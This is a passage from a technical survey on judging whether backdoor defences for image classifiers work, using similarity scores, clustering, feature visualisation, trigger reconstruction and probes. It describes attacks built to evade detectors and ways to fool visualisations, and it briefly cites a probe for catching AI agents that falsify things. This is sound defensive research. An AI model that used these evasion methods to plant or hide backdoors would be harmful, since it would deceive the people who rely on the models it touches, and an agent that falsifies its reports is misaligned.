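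The rescaling also magnifies small differences when the clean model closely resembles the backdoored one. If the clean model's CKA is 0.95, a defended model with a CKA of 0.96 gets a rescaled score of 0.20, and one with a CKA of 0.98 gets 0.60.

In their 2026 paper on forgetting, Zhu, Wei and colleagues use only the last ten of ResNet-18's 20 convolutional layers, because they consider the early ones more general and more sensitive to noise. This makes the score steadier but leaves out any trigger detection in the first half of the network. They also point out that BEC can fall below 0 when the defended model resembles the backdoored one less than the clean model does, so they pass the result through an S-shaped function to keep it between 0 and 1. On their scale, a clean model scores about 0.12 and an undefended backdoored model about 0.88, so their values are not comparable with the original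 BEC values.

### High scores after successful defences

BEC often stayed high even after a defence had stopped the trigger from working, most notably with FST. It was relatively low after I-BAU, FT-SAM and SAU, perhaps because these defences' objectives resemble adversarial training, as Zhu and colleagues suggest.

FST may have a high BEC because it changes the earlier layers little. BEC uses feature maps, which the final layer doesn't produce, so the average probably leaves out the layer FST changes most. Zhu and colleagues do not test how far the earlier layers moved. A tester could check this by reporting each layer's score and repeating the calculation on channels that barely respond to the trigger. If those channels match just as closely, the high BEC reflects how little the network changed overall, not anything specific to the backdoor.

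Zhu and colleagues also compared BEC with the success of their altered triggers. For most attacks the correlation was strong, and backdoors were easier to reactivate after defences that left a higher BEC. But they tested only six defences, and with six points a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. Most reactivation rates were also above 90%, which leaves little variation to explain.

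### What triggered images alone can't reveal

BEC compares the models on triggered images only, and CKA subtracts each neuron's average over those images. If the trigger adds the same vector $v$ to every representation $x_i$, the subtraction removes it:

$$(x_i+v)-\frac1n\sum_j(x_j+v)=x_i-\frac1n\sum_j x_j$$

In the four-image example, neuron 2 equals 1 for both patched images. If only those two images are kept, centring changes both values to 0. The defended network that lost this neuron then scores a perfect 1, so the score can't be used to detect the loss of the patch detector.

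The shared shift may be the most important part of a backdoor. In the undefended CIFAR-10 model that Abad and colleagues studied, moving clean images along the average shift was enough to put them in the target class. Real triggers also change how images differ from one another, and CKA can detect this change. A high BEC therefore shows that the defended model arranges triggered images much as the backdoored model does, but it doesn't show that the trigger still moves them towards the target class.

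A tester can capture the shared shift by putting clean and triggered images in the same matrices, or by measuring the shift directly. *GARD* (2026) measures it directly in CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in a common space. It compares each clean image with its triggered version in a clean model, a backdoored model and that backdoored model after a defence. For the BadVision attack, the defence cut the average distance between the two versions' representations from 0.946 to 0.588 and raised their cosine similarity from 0.548 to 0.817. For the blended-trigger and SIG attacks, the gap shrank substantially but did not return to the clean model's level.

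The distance and the cosine measure nearly the same thing here, so their agreement adds little evidence. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals $2(1-\cos)$, and the reported averages roughly fit this formula.

### When the score and the behaviour disagree

CKA can fall sharply without any change in what a network does. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied what happens when one group of points moves a distance $c$ in a single direction while the rest stay put. If $S$ is the group that stays and $\rho\le\frac12$ its share of the points, the CKA between the original and the altered points approaches

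$$\lim_{c\to\infty}\text{CKA}=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\mathbb E_{x\in S}[x]\|^2}{\mathbb E_{x}[\|x\|^2]}\cdot\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}$$

where $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of directions in which the points vary. The same limit applies if the smaller group moves instead. When that group is a single outlier among 10,000 images, the leading factor is about 1/10,000.

They confirmed this on a CIFAR-10 network by moving one class away from the others without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA dropped to nearly 0, although the same linear classifier classified both versions with over 90% accuracy. A trigger also moves a group of points in roughly one direction. In a set that mixes clean and triggered images, CKA may therefore be very sensitive to this shift, which would help detect a backdoor but make the score unreliable for comparing anything else in the layer.

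Davari and colleagues then trained a network to produce whatever CKA values they wanted between its layers while keeping its outputs the same. Accuracy was 85.9% originally, 85.5% after they maximised the similarity between all layers, and 85.4% after they minimised it. They also made the chart of layer similarities look like a Christmas tree. *Lie Detector* (2025) searches for triggers by looking for inputs on which two models have low CKA, assuming that higher CKA means closer agreement in behaviour. Davari's manipulated networks show that this assumption can fail.

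Simple rescaling can have the same effect. In a ReLU network, multiplying one neuron's output by ten and dividing the next layer's matching weights by ten changes nothing in the final answer, but it changes CKA. Duplicating neurons does too, as *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows with two layers that carry the same two independent signals. One layer has $M$ copies of the first signal and one copy of the second, and the other layer has the reverse. Their CKA is

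$$\frac{2M}{M^2+1}$$

which is only 0.20 for $M=10$. This matters for defences such as FT-SAM, which may work by shrinking unusually large weights. If later weights grow to compensate, the defended model can look less like the backdoored one while its backdoor pathway works as before.

The opposite error is a score that stays high after an important change. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) took the last layer of BERT, a language model, and deleted the directions in which its activations varied least. The difference measured by CKA did not exceed the difference between two networks trained from different random seeds until they had deleted 97% of the directions. By then, a probe's accuracy at classifying the sentiment of film reviews had fallen from 80% to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

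An older measure, the orthogonal Procrustes distance, did better. It rotates one set of representations to match the other as closely as possible and measures what is left:

$$\min_{R^\top R=I}\|B-RA\|_F^2$$

This distance showed the change after about 85% of the directions were gone, when the probe's accuracy was 70%. In the example with the stronger neuron 1, it also responds more than CKA to the loss of the patch detector. The distance is about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 2, while CKA is only 0.00005 below 1. However, *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, cites a benchmark that tested more than 20 measures against differences in models' behaviour and found that none was consistently best.

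Small changes also have little effect on CKA because the drop in the score grows with the square of the change. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) derives this for changes in activations. *AttnDiff* (2026) shows that if the table of dot products between images changes by a relative amount $\varepsilon$, CKA falls by at most $2\varepsilon^2$, so a 10% change lowers it by at most 0.02. Light fine-tuning should therefore leave CKA high in most layers, whether or not it disables the backdoor.

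CKA can be high even for networks that have learned nothing. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) compared the first layers of two ResNets with random weights, which scored 0.99. A pretrained ResNet and its fine-tuned version scored 0.95. Similar input images still have similar representations after one layer of almost any network, so the images account for much of the similarity between networks. When the researchers subtracted the part of each table of dot products that the input images predict, the random pair scored 0.43 and the related pair scored 0.72.

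They used just 20 images for this comparison, which probably inflated the original scores as well. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes how standard CKA approaches 1 even for unrelated data when neurons far outnumber images. For independent random activations with $n$ images and $p$ neurons in each layer, the expected score is roughly

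$$\frac{p}{n+p}$$

so 100 images and 900 neurons give about 0.90. In the early layers of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, a single channel has 1,024 activations per image. Neighbouring activations tend to vary together, which makes the real bias smaller than this formula suggests. A debiased version of CKA removes the inflation, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that its values near zero mean no more agreement than chance would produce.

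BEC corrects for some of this by subtracting the clean model's score, since the clean model is run on the same images and has the same number of neurons, but how well this works depends on which clean model is chosen.

### The clean model has a different history

A defended model starts from the backdoored model's weights, while the clean model usually comes from a separate training run. This difference alone can raise BEC. *AttnDiff* uses CKA to identify which language models derive from which others, because CKA stays near 1 between a model and its modified versions and is low between unrelated families. A defended model may therefore resemble the backdoored model because it was trained from its weights, even if the backdoor is gone.

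Choosing channels only in the backdoored model adds to the problem. CKA doesn't depend on the order of the channels within a set, but the tester must first decide which channels belong to the set. If channel 12 detects the patch in the backdoored model, it probably has a similar role in the defended model but may do something unrelated in a separately trained clean model. This mismatch can lower the clean model's score and so raise the defended model's BEC. The selection can also miss a trigger response that moved to other channels during the defence.

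An exactly purified model comes from the same backdoored model as the other defended models, so if its BEC is as high as that of a model defended with FST, the score mostly reflects that shared origin. Recomputing BEC on randomly chosen channels would also help test whether shared origin explains the score.

The result also depends on which clean model the tester uses. In the two-layer example, replacing the later layer's clean score of 0.40 with 0.30 raises its rescaled score from 0.17 to 0.29, even though the defended model is unchanged. Repeating the comparison with several clean twins would show how large this uncertainty is. The tester could also score one clean twin in place of the defended model, with another as the reference. That twin should score near 0, and its distance from 0 would indicate how much of a small BEC is noise.

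*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that CKA values have no intuitive meaning and finds that they can diverge from functional similarity. Model stitching measures functional similarity by connecting the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer. To test whether a backdoor persists, a tester could connect the defended model's early layers to the backdoored model's later ones and check whether the trigger works. The connecting layer would have to be trained only on clean images, or it might learn the backdoor itself.

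### Adversarial training rearranges the whole network

A low similarity score is especially hard to interpret after adversarial training. In *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) used CKA to compare every pair of layers within normally and adversarially trained networks, none of which had a backdoor. Their experiments used CIFAR-10 and two ten-class subsets of ImageNet.

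In the normally trained networks, neighbouring layers formed blocks whose members resembled each other but not the rest of the network. In the adversarially trained ones, these blocks largely disappeared and even distant layers looked alike. The effect grew as the perturbation budget on CIFAR-10 increased from 2/255 to 16/255, and making the networks much wider barely changed it. Cianfarani and colleagues interpret this as a loss of specialisation, with the harder task using more of the network's capacity. Other similarity measures gave comparable results.

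They also found very little similarity between a normally trained network and an adversarially trained one with the same architecture. A backdoored model would therefore probably look quite different after adversarial training even if its backdoor still worked. The similarity between distant layers also makes the backdoor harder to locate. If layer 5 of the defended model resembles layers 5, 12 and 20 of the backdoored one, a high score at layer 5 does little to show where the backdoor is.

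Applying the same defence to a clean twin helps to interpret a drop in similarity. Suppose the defence lowers the CKA between a backdoored model and its pre-defence version to 0.60. If the clean twin's CKA also falls to 0.60, the drop is no evidence that the defence changed the backdoor. If the twin's CKA falls only to 0.90, the defence changed the backdoored model much more, and the tester has reason to look for the cause in the trigger channels.

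This could affect the BEC results for I-BAU and SAU. Their adversarial objectives might lower BEC by rearranging the network and, separately, make altered triggers less effective. BEC and the effectiveness of altered triggers would then be correlated even if neither reflected how much of the backdoor remained. The rearrangement is probably weaker than in Cianfarani and colleagues' experiments, which trained networks from scratch, because I-BAU and SAU adjust a model that is already trained.

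Cianfarani and colleagues also compared how networks represent ordinary images and adversarial versions of them. In normally trained networks, the two representations were very similar in the early layers, up to a third of the way through the network on the ImageNet subsets, and became dissimilar only towards the end. CKA is insensitive to small changes, which later layers can amplify, so early layers may still respond to a faint trigger even when the similarity score is high.

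### Repair by pushing representations apart

Some researchers have made dissimilarity the goal of a repair. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, adapt a method called Pivotal Tuning, which keeps a frozen copy of the backdoored model and trains a second copy to represent clean images differently. They work in the latent space, the space of representations that the network uses to classify images. Let $C_i$ be the average representation of class $i$ in the frozen model and $\hat C_i$ the average in the model under repair. The loss is

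$$L=L_c+\lambda_S\sum_{i<j}\Big[\cos(C_i-C_j,\hat C_i-\hat C_j)+\cos(\hat C_i,\hat C_j)\Big]+\lambda_P\|\tilde\theta-\theta\|_2$$

where $L_c$ is the usual loss on clean images, $\tilde\theta$ and $\theta$ are the frozen and trainable weights, and $\lambda_S$ and $\lambda_P$ set the balance. The first cosine penalises the model for separating two classes along the same direction as before. The second pushes the classes apart within the repaired model. The last term keeps the weights close to the original ones, which helps to preserve accuracy.

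Lukas and Kerschbaum expect their repair method to move clean images in the latent space while leaving triggered images where they were, so that the trigger no longer brings an image close to the target class. They tested six poisoning attacks and report that the method repaired every CIFAR-10 model with 1% of the training data as clean examples, but needed 2.5% on ImageNet. Accuracy fell by at most two percentage points.

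The new directions do not guarantee that the backdoor was removed. If all of a network's representations were rotated by a right angle and its final layer were rotated to match, the first cosine would drop to 0, but the model would give the same answers to clean and triggered images, and CKA would still be 1. The penalty on weight changes discourages such a rotation, and the low attack success rates suggest that the repaired models changed by more than a rotation.

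NAD does the reverse and pulls the model's activations towards those of a fine-tuned copy. Lukas and Kerschbaum argue that this copy can pass on whatever remains of its own backdoor. Their own method has a different weakness, because it assumes that a repaired model exists close to the original weights. To exploit this assumption, they designed an attack in which someone who controls training confines the backdoor to a small random subset of the weights. Removing the backdoor then requires larger changes to those weights. This backdoor was harder to detect and repair than one planted through poisoned data alone.

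## Looking at features: clusters, saliency maps, feature visualisation and reconstructed triggers

A similarity score reduces a whole layer to one number, which doesn't show what the layer responds to. To find that out, researchers turn activations or gradients into something a person can look at. The four main ways of doing this have different requirements.

| Method | What the tester sees | What the tester needs |
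|---|---|---|
| Clustering | How the activations of one class group together | The suspect training data, or images with the trigger |
| Saliency map | The pixels that most affect a prediction | An image with the trigger |
| Feature visualisation | A synthetic image that strongly excites a neuron or class | The weights and a neuron or class to examine |
| Trigger reconstruction | The smallest pattern that sends many images to one class | The weights and some clean images |

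A buyer who knows nothing about the trigger can use feature visualisation and trigger reconstruction. Saliency maps are mainly useful to a researcher who already has a triggered image.

### Two groups under one label

When an attacker relabels patched images as airplanes, the training set's airplane class contains both real airplanes and patched images of other things. The network learns to label them all as airplanes, but it recognises the real ones by their shape and the others by the patch, so their activations often form two groups. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) suggest two reasons for this separation in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. The trigger's signal has to be strong enough to outweigh everything else in the image, and the network may learn the trigger as a shortcut that has little to do with its normal task.

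Two early defences search the training data for such groups. Activation clustering sorts all examples with one label into two groups by the similarity of their activations and removes the group that looks suspicious. The spectral-signature method finds directions that capture how the activations vary and removes the examples farthest from the class average along those directions.

A short calculation shows when the second method can work. Suppose that a share $p$ of the class is poisoned and that the average activations of the clean and poisoned examples are a distance $D$ apart. The gap between the groups then adds a variance of

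$$p(1-p)D^2$$

along the line that joins them. The overall average lies $pD$ from the clean group and $(1-p)D$ from the poisoned one. With 500 poisoned examples among 5,500, the poisoned group is ten times as far from the average as the clean group, so it stands out. With very few poisoned examples, the added variance disappears into the ordinary variation between airplanes. With exactly half the class poisoned, both groups are equally far from the average, and distance can't show which one to remove.

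### The same search in adversarially trained networks

Two studies from 2020 seem to have conflicting results on whether clustering can expose a backdoor after adversarial training. In *Exposing Backdoors in Robust Machine Learning Models*, Soremekun, Udeshi and colleagues detected every backdoored network they tested, but Weng and colleagues found that activation clustering and spectral signatures failed.

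Soremekun and colleagues relied on the fact that changing an image step by step to raise an adversarially trained network's score for one class tends to make the image look like that class to a person. In a backdoored network, some of the images synthesised for the target class looked like the class and others showed the trigger. The method therefore starts from 500 training images and alters each towards the class under test. It records the last hidden layer's activations for these synthetic images and for the real training images of that class. An algorithm called t-SNE then reduces the activations to a few dimensions, keeping neighbours together as far as possible, and a second algorithm counts the clusters.

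A clean class should produce two clusters, one of real images and one of synthetic images. The researchers trained six backdoored networks and three clean ones on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. All 84 clean classes had two clusters, and the six target classes had three or four. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, calls this method AEGIS and notes that it works only on adversarially trained networks.

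Six detections out of six is a small sample, and the true miss rate could still be as high as 39% at the 95% confidence level. The number of clusters also depends on the settings. t-SNE doesn't preserve the distances between groups, and the researchers used a different cluster width for each dataset. A defender with a new dataset would have to choose the width without known backdoors to check it against.

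Weng and colleagues instead measured the share of removed training examples that were poisoned. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results in percent. The "chance" columns, calculated from the class sizes, give the share expected if a defender removed examples from the target class at random.

| Training data poisoned | Spectral, normal training | Clustering, normal training | Chance | Spectral, adversarial training | Clustering, adversarial training | Chance |
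|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81.6 | 100 | 33 | 50.1 | 48.2 | 50 |
| 1% | 24.4 | 100 | 9 | 10.6 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 0.5% | 2.4 | 5.6 | 5 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5 |

In the adversarially trained network, both detectors did no better than chance at any poisoning rate. The 5% result is weak evidence about spectral signatures, because half the target class was poisoned and the method could not have worked even if the clean and poisoned examples were perfectly separate. The results at 1% are stronger evidence. At 0.5%, the detectors also failed in the normally trained CIFAR-10 network, although they still worked in a normally trained ImageNet network.

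The two networks differed in both training method and labels. The normally trained network learned from changed labels and the adversarially trained one from correct labels, so either difference could explain the failure. With correct labels, the poisoned images in the airplane class do show airplanes. The network can represent them much like other airplane images and add a response to the sticker, so the poisoned images have less reason to form a separate group.

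However, poisoned images with correct labels can sometimes be detected. Qi and colleagues tested a clean-label attack on normally trained CIFAR-10 networks, and spectral signatures detected 94.4% of the poisoned images. Unlike Weng's attack, which adds only a sticker, this attack also distorts the images. The distortion makes their normal features harder to use and probably makes the network rely more on the trigger.

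The two 2020 studies are therefore compatible. Soremekun and colleagues used changed labels and looked for a suspicious class with synthetic images. Weng and colleagues used correct labels in their adversarially trained networks and looked for individual poisoned examples among real images. Running Weng's detectors on an adversarially trained network with changed labels, and AEGIS on one with correct labels, would help settle what adversarial training itself does.

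### Poisoned examples that blend in

Even in normally trained networks, the separation is a habit of common attacks and not a necessary feature of backdoors. Qi and colleagues measured it with the silhouette score. For each example, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its own group and $b$ its average distance to the other group. The score is the average of

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

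which is near 1 for groups that are far apart and near 0 for groups that overlap. They compared ordinary attacks with two that they had designed to avoid separation, using 150 mislabelled images in most cases. The table gives the share of poisoned images that each detector found on CIFAR-10. SPECTRE is a later detector based on robust statistics.

| Attack | Silhouette score | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
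|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.47 | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Input-specific | 0.44 | 87.8% | 30.6% | 99.8% |
| Clean-label | 0.40 | 94.4% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Blended | 0.26 | 53.8% | 0% | 96.4% |
| Blended, designed to blend in | 0.11 | 13.3% | 0% | 6.9% |
| Patch, designed to blend in | 0.09 | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |

The numbers are averages of three runs, so the 33.3% for activation clustering may mean that it found everything in one run and nothing in the other two. The specially designed patch attack worked 97.5% of the time before any defence, and at least 93% of the time after each detector had filtered the data and the researchers had retrained the network. The blended version worked 76.5% of the time before any defence.

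Poisoned and clean examples still differed somewhat when Qi and colleagues used the true labels, which a defender doesn't have, to find the boundary that best separated them. The designed attacks also became easier to detect when the number of poisoned images grew to 1,000.

One response is to follow an image through the whole network instead of examining one layer. Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *TED-LaST*, build on their earlier method, TED. For an image that the network labels "airplane", they sort a set of reference images by their distance from it at layer $l$ and record the position, $K_l$, of the first airplane. For a real airplane, $K_l$ should be low at most layers. A frog image with the trigger starts among non-airplane images and moves closer to the airplanes as it passes through the network, so its $K_l$ values change more from layer to layer.

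TED-LaST weights each layer by how clearly the class stands apart from the others there:

$$\big(w_1K_1,\;w_2K_2,\;\dots,\;w_NK_N\big)$$

It then compares this sequence with those of clean images from the predicted class, using 200 clean, labelled images per class. TED had compared each image with clean images of every class, which made it easier for a poisoned image to look normal.

The new method raised the F1 score against Qi's two designed attacks on CIFAR-10, from 69.4% to 93.7% for the blended attack and from 79.3% to 92.9% for the patch attack. The F1 score combines the share of poisoned images caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The test used equal numbers of clean and poisoned images, and the blended result works out to catching about 93% of poisoned images and wrongly flagging about 6% of clean ones. At those rates, if only one input in 1,000 carried the trigger, fewer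 than 2% of the alarms would be correct.

TED-LaST would also miss a dormant backdoor, because it compares an image with its predicted class. If a repaired network labels a patched frog image "frog", the image's path through the layers should look normal for a frog. A tester who knows the trigger could instead measure the image's distance to airplanes, and check whether the image still moves closer to them in the middle layers before moving away again.

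Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, replace distance with information. They estimate how much the last hidden layer $T$ retains about the input $X$:

$$I(X;T)=\sum_{x,t}p(x,t)\log\frac{p(x,t)}{p(x)\,p(t)}$$

This quantity is nearly useless in an ordinary network. The network computes $T$ from $X$ without randomness, so tiny differences in the activations can identify each of the $n$ inputs, and the result is $\log n$. The researchers therefore trained networks with random noise in their activations, which hides these differences.

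When a patch attack poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, the target class retained more information than the others, apparently because the network encoded both the patch and the original object. With 1% poisoned, the target class was almost indistinguishable from the rest, so this class-wide measure is least useful at low poisoning rates, when defenders need it most. The poisoned images still differed from clean ones, but a defender doesn't know in advance which images are poisoned.

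The information measure and the clusters also rank attacks differently. Liu, Zhang and colleagues rate the patch attack as one of the stealthiest because its information values stay close to those of clean classes. But in their t-SNE plots, the patched images quickly form a separate cluster, and the patch attack had the highest silhouette score in Qi's tests. Liu and Zhang's plots also show clean-label images merging into the target class, whereas Qi's detectors found most such images. Poisoning rates and training methods differed, but an attack that is stealthy by one measure isn't necessarily stealthy by another.

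### Saliency maps and synthetic images

If a network labels a patched frog "airplane" because of the patch, a saliency map should highlight the patch. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 saliency tools on two networks with patch backdoors. Each tool was given an image containing the trigger, and its map was compared with the trigger's true position. Most of the tools did not clearly outperform an edge detector, which marks outlines without using the network.

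Feature visualisation requires no triggered image. It searches for an input that maximises the activation $a_k$ of a chosen neuron or class:

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\;\big[a_k(x)-\lambda R(x)\big]$$

The penalty $R$ discourages meaningless noise, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. If a forked tail activates the class "swallow", forked tails should appear in the picture, and so should any planted trigger that activates the class.

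Casper and colleagues measured how often people could recognise a trigger in such pictures. They planted 12 backdoors in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

- Four responded to a patch, such as a smiley face or a green star.
- Four responded to a visual style, such as wood grain or jaguar fur applied to the whole image.
- Four responded to an ordinary object in the photograph. A fork, for example, made the network answer "cicada".

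The patches and styles worked on 82% to 100% of images, and the objects on 31% to 43%. Nine synthesis methods then produced ten pictures for each backdoor. The researchers asked 1,000 people to pick the true trigger from eight options. Each method was judged by 100 people, and the remaining 100 saw the pictures from all nine methods together.

The best single method reached 49%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Combining all nine methods did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. No method was generally successful on the style triggers. The task was easier than a real inspection because the tools were given the target class, the triggers were easy to recognise, and participants chose from a list that included the right answer.

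The results for inner neurons matter most for locating a backdoor. Casper and colleagues doubled the activation of each neuron in the second-to-last layer, found the ten that most increased the target class's score, and visualised those. People did worse with these pictures than with pictures of the target class's output neuron. The researchers suggest that a network recognises a trigger through a pattern across several neurons, and that many of the selected neurons also respond to unrelated things. A neuron may therefore help to detect the trigger even if its picture doesn't show it.

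Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that one entry in this follow-up competition beat the 49% record. Contestants also tried to name four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant) without multiple-choice options. Of the five entries, two identified all four triggers, two identified three and one identified only the spoon.

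Both of the fully successful entries compared the backdoored network with a clean one. TextCAVs, one of the two, starts from a word such as "carrot" and converts it into a direction $v$ in the network's activations, using a separate model that links words and images. The slope of the class score along that direction shows how sensitive the class is to the concept:

$$S=v\cdot\nabla_a f_k(a)$$

It then ranks the words by how much more sensitive the backdoored network is to them than the clean one is. Without this comparison, the top of the list would include many concepts that naturally belong to the class. The other successful entry trained an image generator to produce effective patches and looked for classes that only the backdoored network confused with the target. Style triggers remained unsolved.

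Synthetic pictures have a further weakness, because they are unlike the images a network normally receives. In 2023, Geirhos and colleagues reported that someone can make visualisations show things unrelated to what the network does. A simple construction shows how this is possible. Let a neuron compute

$$u(x)=(1-s(x))\,a(x)+s(x)\,b(x)$$

where $s(x)$ is 0 for photographs and 1 for the noisy images on which the search starts. On photographs, the neuron follows $a$ and could detect a trigger. During the search it follows $b$, so the picture shows whatever excites $b$. An attacker who controls the training could aim for this effect, and a tester who checks the neuron only with synthetic images would not notice it. Running real images through the network and comparing the neuron's activations with its picture would help to expose the mismatch.

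### Reconstructed triggers and natural backdoors

Neural Cleanse, the defence that Weng and colleagues combined with adversarial training, searches for the trigger itself. It describes a patch by a pattern $\delta$ and a mask $m$, which sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces, and solves

$$\min_{m,\delta}\;\sum_x \ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\delta),\,t\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The first term rewards sending every image to class $t$, and the second keeps the mask small. The defender repeats the search for every class. In a clean network it should take a fairly large patch to turn every image into an airplane, so a class with an unusually small mask is suspicious.

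Soremekun and colleagues expected trigger reconstruction to fail on adversarially trained networks because these are designed to resist perturbations. It succeeded in Weng's experiments, probably because a patch can lie far outside the perturbation limit. The reconstructed pattern also looked more like the true trigger in the adversarially trained network, though the difference in labels may have contributed.

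The greater difficulty is that clean networks have small triggers too. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 models trained on clean data, including 40 image classifiers, for "natural backdoors". These are fixed transformations that nobody planted but that make a model assign most images to one class. The researchers accepted a trigger only if it was no larger than a planted trigger of the same kind. Neural Cleanse found 24 such triggers, and their own more general search found 315.

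In one ImageNet network, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture caused 93.82% of 50,000 test images to get the same label. The planted patch used for comparison covered 4.6%. Across 20 clean CIFAR-10 networks, the best natural patches worked 88% of the time on average. Warping triggers like WaNet's were much rarer and worked 32% of the time on average. Adding the word "tomatoes" made one language model classify 90% of positive film reviews as negative.

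Some categories in the count are less alarming than others. One pastes half of another image over the original, which worked almost 100% of the time, but classifying an image as "airplane" when half of it shows an airplane is hardly a malfunction. The small patches are more concerning. Many triggers that Tao and colleagues built using three networks also worked on others with different architectures, which suggests that the networks had learned the same misleading patterns from the shared training data.

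Adversarial training removed some of these weaknesses but greatly reduced ordinary accuracy. Tao and colleagues tested five adversarially trained ImageNet networks. At small perturbation limits, patches within the maximum patch size still worked more than 70% of the time. At the largest limit, the search needed an oversized patch, but the network's ordinary accuracy was 56.13%, compared with 75.80% after normal training. Stronger adversarial training didn't always give more protection against triggers that change an image's style, which worked 20% of the time at a perturbation limit of 1 and 60% at a limit of 3.

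A small reconstructed trigger therefore doesn't prove that a network was poisoned or, after a repair, that the original backdoor survived. Fine-pruning, ANP and NAD did little to remove natural backdoors, so a successfully repaired network could still have several triggers that it would have had without the poisoning. The useful comparison is again with a clean twin that has been through the same defence. If the smallest airplane patch covers 12 pixels in the repaired network and 40 in the twin, the poisoning has probably left something behind. If it covers about 40 in both, the patch is no evidence either way about whether the backdoor survived.

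In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) show that without assumptions about the structure of the training data, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature, so no better search can avoid the problem entirely. Suppose a photo agency's watermark appears on many airplane pictures and nowhere else. An attacker who stamped the same mark on the same pictures would produce an identical dataset and therefore an identical trained network. Khaddaj and colleagues' own detector assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, which might not be true of an attack with a weak trigger.

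### Reading a layer from a picture

A reconstructed trigger or a synthetic image for a class depends on the network's final output. It can show that some path leads from a pattern to the label, but not which layers the path uses. It can also miss a backdoor that a repair such as FST has cut near the network's output, because a search for a high airplane score is then unlikely to find the patch.

A tester who knows the trigger can plot the features of clean and patched images at each layer. If the two groups separate at some layer, that layer carries information about the patch. This alone is weak evidence of a backdoor, because patched and clean images differ in their pixels, and the first layers of a clean network may separate them too. The evidence would be stronger if patched frogs lay closer to airplanes than to clean frogs at a middle layer of the repaired network, but not at that layer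 of the defended clean twin. Even then, the plot wouldn't show whether later layers use the difference.

Overlapping groups are just as ambiguous. A two-dimensional plot discards most of a layer's directions, and a weak trigger signal may lie in one of those. Once the researchers in Qi's experiments knew which group each example belonged to, they could partly separate examples that had looked thoroughly mixed.

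Casper's survey gives a rough idea of how little a failed search should reassure a defender. Suppose that the odds are even that a backdoor has survived a repair, and that one person looks at pictures from the best method and picks from eight possible triggers. If the backdoor still works, the person picks the right trigger 49% of the time. If it has gone, the person does so only by chance, 12.5% of the time. A wrong answer then lowers the probability of survival to

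$$\frac{0.5\times0.51}{0.5\times0.51+0.5\times0.875}\approx 37\%$$

People could not reliably recognise style triggers, so for one of these the probability would stay close to 50%. Those figures come from backdoors at full strength, and a partly suppressed backdoor would probably be harder to see.

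## Training probes to read a backdoor from a layer

Unlike a two-dimensional plot, a probe searches all of a layer's directions for one that separates two labelled groups of inputs. It takes little compute to train and gives a score that a tester can compare across layers and models. But a high score can also have causes unrelated to a backdoor.

### How a linear probe works

The tester runs labelled inputs through the network, records the activation vector $h_\ell(x)$ at layer $\ell$, and fits a small classifier to those vectors while leaving the network's own weights alone. A linear probe gives each input the score

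$$s(x)=w^\top h_\ell(x)+b$$

Logistic regression turns this score into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-s(x)})$, and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities fit the training labels as well as possible. A simpler method, the difference of means, sets $w$ to the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones. It doesn't use correlations between neurons, as logistic regression can, but it works with very few examples.

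The tester then scores inputs that were not used to fit the probe, because a linear probe on 512 neurons can fit almost any labelling of 512 images perfectly, even a random one.

The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example outranks a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC}=P\big(s(x^+)>s(x^-)\big)+\tfrac12P\big(s(x^+)=s(x^-)\big)$$

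Suppose three patched images score 5, 3 and 2, and three clean ones score 4, 1 and 0. The patched image scores higher in seven of the nine patched-clean pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

AUROC doesn't depend on a chosen threshold, so it can make a probe look more useful than it is. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for detecting when an AI agent falsifies something had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of falsifications when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%.

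### Trigger, misbehaviour or backdoor

What a probe learns to detect depends on the examples.

| What the probe should detect | Positive examples | Negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger is in the input | Inputs with the trigger | Inputs without it |
| The model is about to misbehave | Inputs that produce the planted behaviour | Inputs that don't, including triggered ones |
| The model has a backdoor | Backdoored models | Clean models |

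In the undefended CIFAR-10 model, the patch almost always makes the model misclassify an image as an airplane. Images with the patch and images the model will misclassify this way are therefore practically the same set, so a probe can't learn to tell the two properties apart. After FST, a probe might still detect the patch in nearly every image that has it, even though the patch hardly ever changes the model's prediction.

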